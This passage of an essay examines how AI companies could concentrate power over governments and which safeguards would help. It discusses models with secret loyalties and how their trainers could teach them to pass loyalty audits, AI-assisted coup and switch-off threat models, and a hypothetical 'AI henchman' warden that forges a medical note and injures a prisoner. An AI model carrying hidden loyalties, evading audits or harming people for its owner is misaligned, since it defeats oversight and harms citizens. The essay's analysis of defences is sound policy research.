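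Officials and executives might also merge into one ruling group, as they begin to do on the council in Hadshar's story. Hammond expects the owners of the strongest AI companies to resemble what the sociologist C. Wright Mills called the power elite, a network of military, business and political leaders in mid-twentieth-century America. In a small sign of such closeness, the US Army made four technology executives, including senior figures from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, part-time lieutenant colonels in June 2025 so they could advise it. This is weak evidence of a merger, because the four joined an existing chain of command and the army could dismiss them.

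A merged elite would be hard to detect by testing whether a government can defy the companies. The government might pass every such test, since the people who ran it would rarely want anything the companies opposed. A more useful test would be whether voters could remove the people who make the main decisions, and whether policy would change if they did.

### Why the published odds are little help

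80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration likely enough to be very concerning but gives no probability. Carvalho (2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, describes a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a "tail risk", meaning an improbable but very damaging outcome.

Forecasts exist for some parts of this scenario. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. It also reports that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey saw a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. These estimates are little help in predicting who would govern afterwards, because an elected government could own the weapons and explosive progress could be spread among many companies.

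Multiplying the probabilities of the scenario's five steps doesn't give a sound estimate either. All five would happen about 3% of the time if each had a 50% chance of following from the ones before, and about 33% of the time if each had an 80% chance. Nobody can currently tell which assumption is closer to correct, and some versions of the scenario skip a step. Forecasters would also have to agree on what counts as losing real authority, which is much harder to verify than a coup.

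A large state with several suppliers, its own tax inspectors and data centres on its territory would have a much better chance of keeping its authority than a small one that rents its whole administration from a single foreign company.

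## Safeguards and what each would prevent

A government that pays a single AI company to run its administration could start protecting itself by hiring a second company. Researchers have proposed many other safeguards, which would block different steps in the process by which a government becomes ceremonial. Few laws or contracts require them so far.

### Dependence on one supplier

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company could subvert enough weapons to stage a coup. Hiring several weapons makers would not be enough if they all designed their products with the same company's AI.

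On the podcast AXRP, Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a military robot while a rival's AI could shut it down. A coup would then need both systems to be disloyal. But either company could still stop the robot, which might be all the power that a company ruling from behind a parliament needed. An army more worried about a switch-off than a coup could divide its robots between the suppliers, so that half would keep working if one company withdrew.

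Rival companies can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that they found no serious misalignment, although some OpenAI models would help with simulated terrorist plots. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access over a dispute that both companies said was unrelated to the tests. A government that wanted such tests to continue would have to write them into its contracts.

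Switching suppliers takes time, so a government also needs people who can do the work in the meantime. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. Suppose the US tax agency automated its work but kept 10,000 people, about a tenth of its staff in early 2025. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 0.03% of federal receipts. They would lose their skills if they only watched the AI, so the agency would sometimes have to run without it. EU law already makes banks plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier, but governments rarely require the same of themselves.

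State-owned compute would let a government run an open-weight model that no company could switch off. At the price OpenAI agreed with Oracle, 100 megawatts of computing capacity would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Britain's Isambard-AI, a much smaller public research computer that opened in 2025, cost £225 million. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster, but the legislature still has to pay for it. The government would also have to buy new chips every few years, and public compute would lose much of its value if companies stopped releasing good open-weight models.

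### Hidden loyalties and secret work

The experiments by Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors looking for secret loyalties need to see a model's training data. Forethought also wants auditors to see the training code and its change history. Davidson told AXRP that the staff who train a model should not have access to the tests for loyalties, because they could train the model to pass them.

Auditors can take a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code calculated from the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. If anyone later alters the model, the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when it was taken, so Davidson suggests that companies also deposit copies of their models in a secure place. Auditors could test the copies again years later with better tools, and an executive could not destroy the evidence. However, the store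 would be an obvious target for spies.

Some secret loyalties may be easier to find than others. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes models that take one fixed action in response to a trigger from those that constantly judge how to help their principal. A company that wanted to influence a whole government would probably need the second kind, since it could not predict every decision that mattered. Such a model would act on its loyalty more often, giving auditors more chances to detect it.

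OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules for how their models should behave, but publishing rules does not prove that a company trained its models only on them. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI agree to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but the code does not specifically require a search for secret loyalties.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said its evaluators would have about as much access as an employee. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other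 significant business with the companies they assess.

An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly put some factories under a system that assigned them auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

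Evaluators also need to be free to publish their findings. On 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information. But an evaluator explaining how a model acquired a secret loyalty would probably have to describe the model's training, which a company could call a trade secret. Researchers also said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often fail to predict how AI systems behave in the real world.

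Employees may notice problems that evaluators miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the alleged frauds.

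California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines a catastrophe mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage. An engineer who discovered that a model was quietly biasing a ministry's decisions might not be protected. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

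Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up a board to oversee AI systems used only internally, limit who has access to the strongest ones, and tell government agencies what these systems can do before using them. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries would give officials some warning if developers assessed the risks honestly.

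### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents serve their owners only within the law. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". A human official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit, but an AI henchman would care only about keeping its boss out of trouble.

In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same thing in a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person and the medical staff did not know the note was false.

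O'Keefe and his co-authors would require agents to pass a test before taking on sensitive government work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that agents must obey the law even when instructed not to. Courts could also cancel official decisions that came from an AI henchman. *Law-Following AI* is more tentative about private companies, because requiring approval for every agent could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty.

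*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains the long-standing legal assumption that people who act for someone else must still obey the law themselves. Applying this principle to AI is harder because, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when vast numbers of fast AI agents do, and many laws depend on a person's intent.

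Someone must also decide what an unclear law means. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules privately intended, they gain too much power. If it always defers to a supreme court, the judges could stage a coup. If it interprets the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Davidson suggested that the AI could predict what the judges would decide in good faith.

AI could also follow the law too rigidly. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, observed that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that an automated army would have a built-in answer to which side it should support in a constitutional crisis, even if no one had considered the question.

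Law-following AI's most serious weakness in this scenario is that it would enforce any law parliament passed. It could stop a company from seizing power by force, but a company that already controlled parliament could legalize whatever it wanted. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly desirable".

### More than one person in command

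Forethought recommends that nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup alone. Human officers could each command a small group of machines, or several officials could have to approve any large operation. If each of seven officials independently had a 10% chance of supporting an illegal order, and at least five had to approve it, the chance of approval would be about 0.02%, compared with 10% if one official decided alone.

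The rule could also delay lawful orders. If each official can be reached 90% of the time, at least five of the seven will be available in about 97% of emergencies, but all seven in only 48%. If one president had appointed all seven, they might agree too often to be an effective check. The United States already forbids anyone to work alone on a nuclear weapon, but the president can order its use without anyone else's approval.

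Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have an off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. The government would have to hold the switch, because a supplier that held it would gain the power it was meant to limit.

Current laws restrict private ownership of armed drones and explosives, but a factory that makes delivery robots could soon switch to making weapons. Forethought would therefore base oversight on what a factory could produce. This would put inspectors in many ordinary factories, where they would need their own way to check what the machines could do.

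### Sharing the wealth

A tax on AI profits could pay for public services after wages fell, but a few companies would still supply most of the revenue. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1% of world output. Such a promise costs little today because no company is close to that threshold. But a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

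Governments could instead own part of the companies. If half of American pay became AI profits of about $10 trillion a year, a 10% public stake would earn $1 trillion, or roughly $2,900 per American. But the government would then lose money whenever it restrained the companies, so it would have a reason to protect their profits, as Parliament had with the East India Company's income after 1767.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. A public fund can share wealth for decades, but recipients depend on politicians to keep paying them.

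Citizens could also own shares directly. A 2025 US law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in an investment account, at a total of about $3.6 billion a year. Anthropic's market value fell by about 70 times that amount on its first day of trading. Even much larger accounts would give citizens little control over companies whose founders hold special voting shares.

### Limiting political money

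Campaign spending limits can help people without rich backers compete. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, studied a Brazilian reform that set different limits in similar towns. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made mayors less likely to win re-election.

The US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending in 1976 and did the same for companies' independent spending in 2010, so Congress could not simply copy Brazil. It could require more disclosure, which the court has mostly upheld, and make political nonprofits name their donors. But neither limits nor disclosure would reveal the influence of an AI adviser that never gives anyone money. Legislatures and agencies would have to record which company's AI had drafted a bill or assessed its effects.

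### The danger of strong officials

A law that lets a minister suspend any AI system that threatens national security can protect the state from a company, but it can also help an official turn a company's AI against his opponents. Suppose one minister uses the law against a company whose software has been hiding the company's profits from the tax agency. Her successor then threatens to suspend another company's system because it refuses to list the opposition's donors. The company makes the system comply, and the public never hears about the threat.

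Parliament could reduce this danger by letting a regulator suspend a company's system but not choose its replacement. A court could review each suspension within days, and opposition members could see the evidence. Forethought similarly recommends sharing information about powerful AI with representatives of all major parties. These checks would give a dangerous company a little more time, and they would fail if the courts and the opposition were already too weak to resist the minister.

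A single national AI project would tempt officials even more. Davidson thought a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the situation in 2025, when few rules constrained either companies or presidents. He expected several regulated companies to be safer still. 80,000 Hours adds that warnings about power grabs could start a scramble for power if each side feared the other would act first.

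### Could concentration make AI safer?

Some forms of concentration might reduce other dangers. A company without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety in order to release a model first. Fewer companies would also hold models that could help someone make a biological weapon, so thieves would have fewer targets. If thieves had a 2% chance each year of stealing such a model from any one company, the yearly chance of at least one theft among five companies would be almost 10%.

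Better security could achieve the same reduction without a monopoly. If each of the five cut its risk to 0.4%, their combined risk would be about 2%. A single American company might also still race against Chinese ones and so lack the time to be careful. 80,000 Hours also argues that the contest to become the only company could make everyone more reckless, and that many safeguards protect against both dangers. For example, a loyalty audit might also reveal that an AI system had developed harmful goals of its own.

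80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks overall. That uncertainty is a poor reason to give one company power that voters might never be able to take back.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how well evidence supports them, not by how much they would matter under extreme automation.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Why it might not apply |
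|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers and a working backup | The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, while Ukraine could not replace Starlink | One company could get far ahead of the others |
| Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays | The experiment in Gujarat | Pollution is easier to measure than loyalty |
| Whistleblower protection | The study of American corporate fraud | An automated company has few employees |
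| Several people in command of force | South Korean soldiers' reluctance in 2024 | A few officials might agree more easily than thousands of soldiers |
| Political spending limits | The Brazilian reform | Local campaigns differ from national lobbying |
| Public funds and stakes | Norway and Alaska | Both governments could claim oil revenue without buying companies |
| State-owned compute | Open-weight models have stayed close to the best | Companies could stop releasing them |
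| Technical audits for loyalties | Experiments on small models | A leading company could hide a loyalty better |
| Law-following AI | Mostly legal and theoretical arguments | A company could influence the law itself |

Automation would weaken several of the better-supported safeguards by removing the employees and soldiers they rely on. Governments would then depend more on technical audits and law-following AI, both of which are barely tested. Researchers could test them further now, while people still do most of the work and a failed experiment would do little harm.
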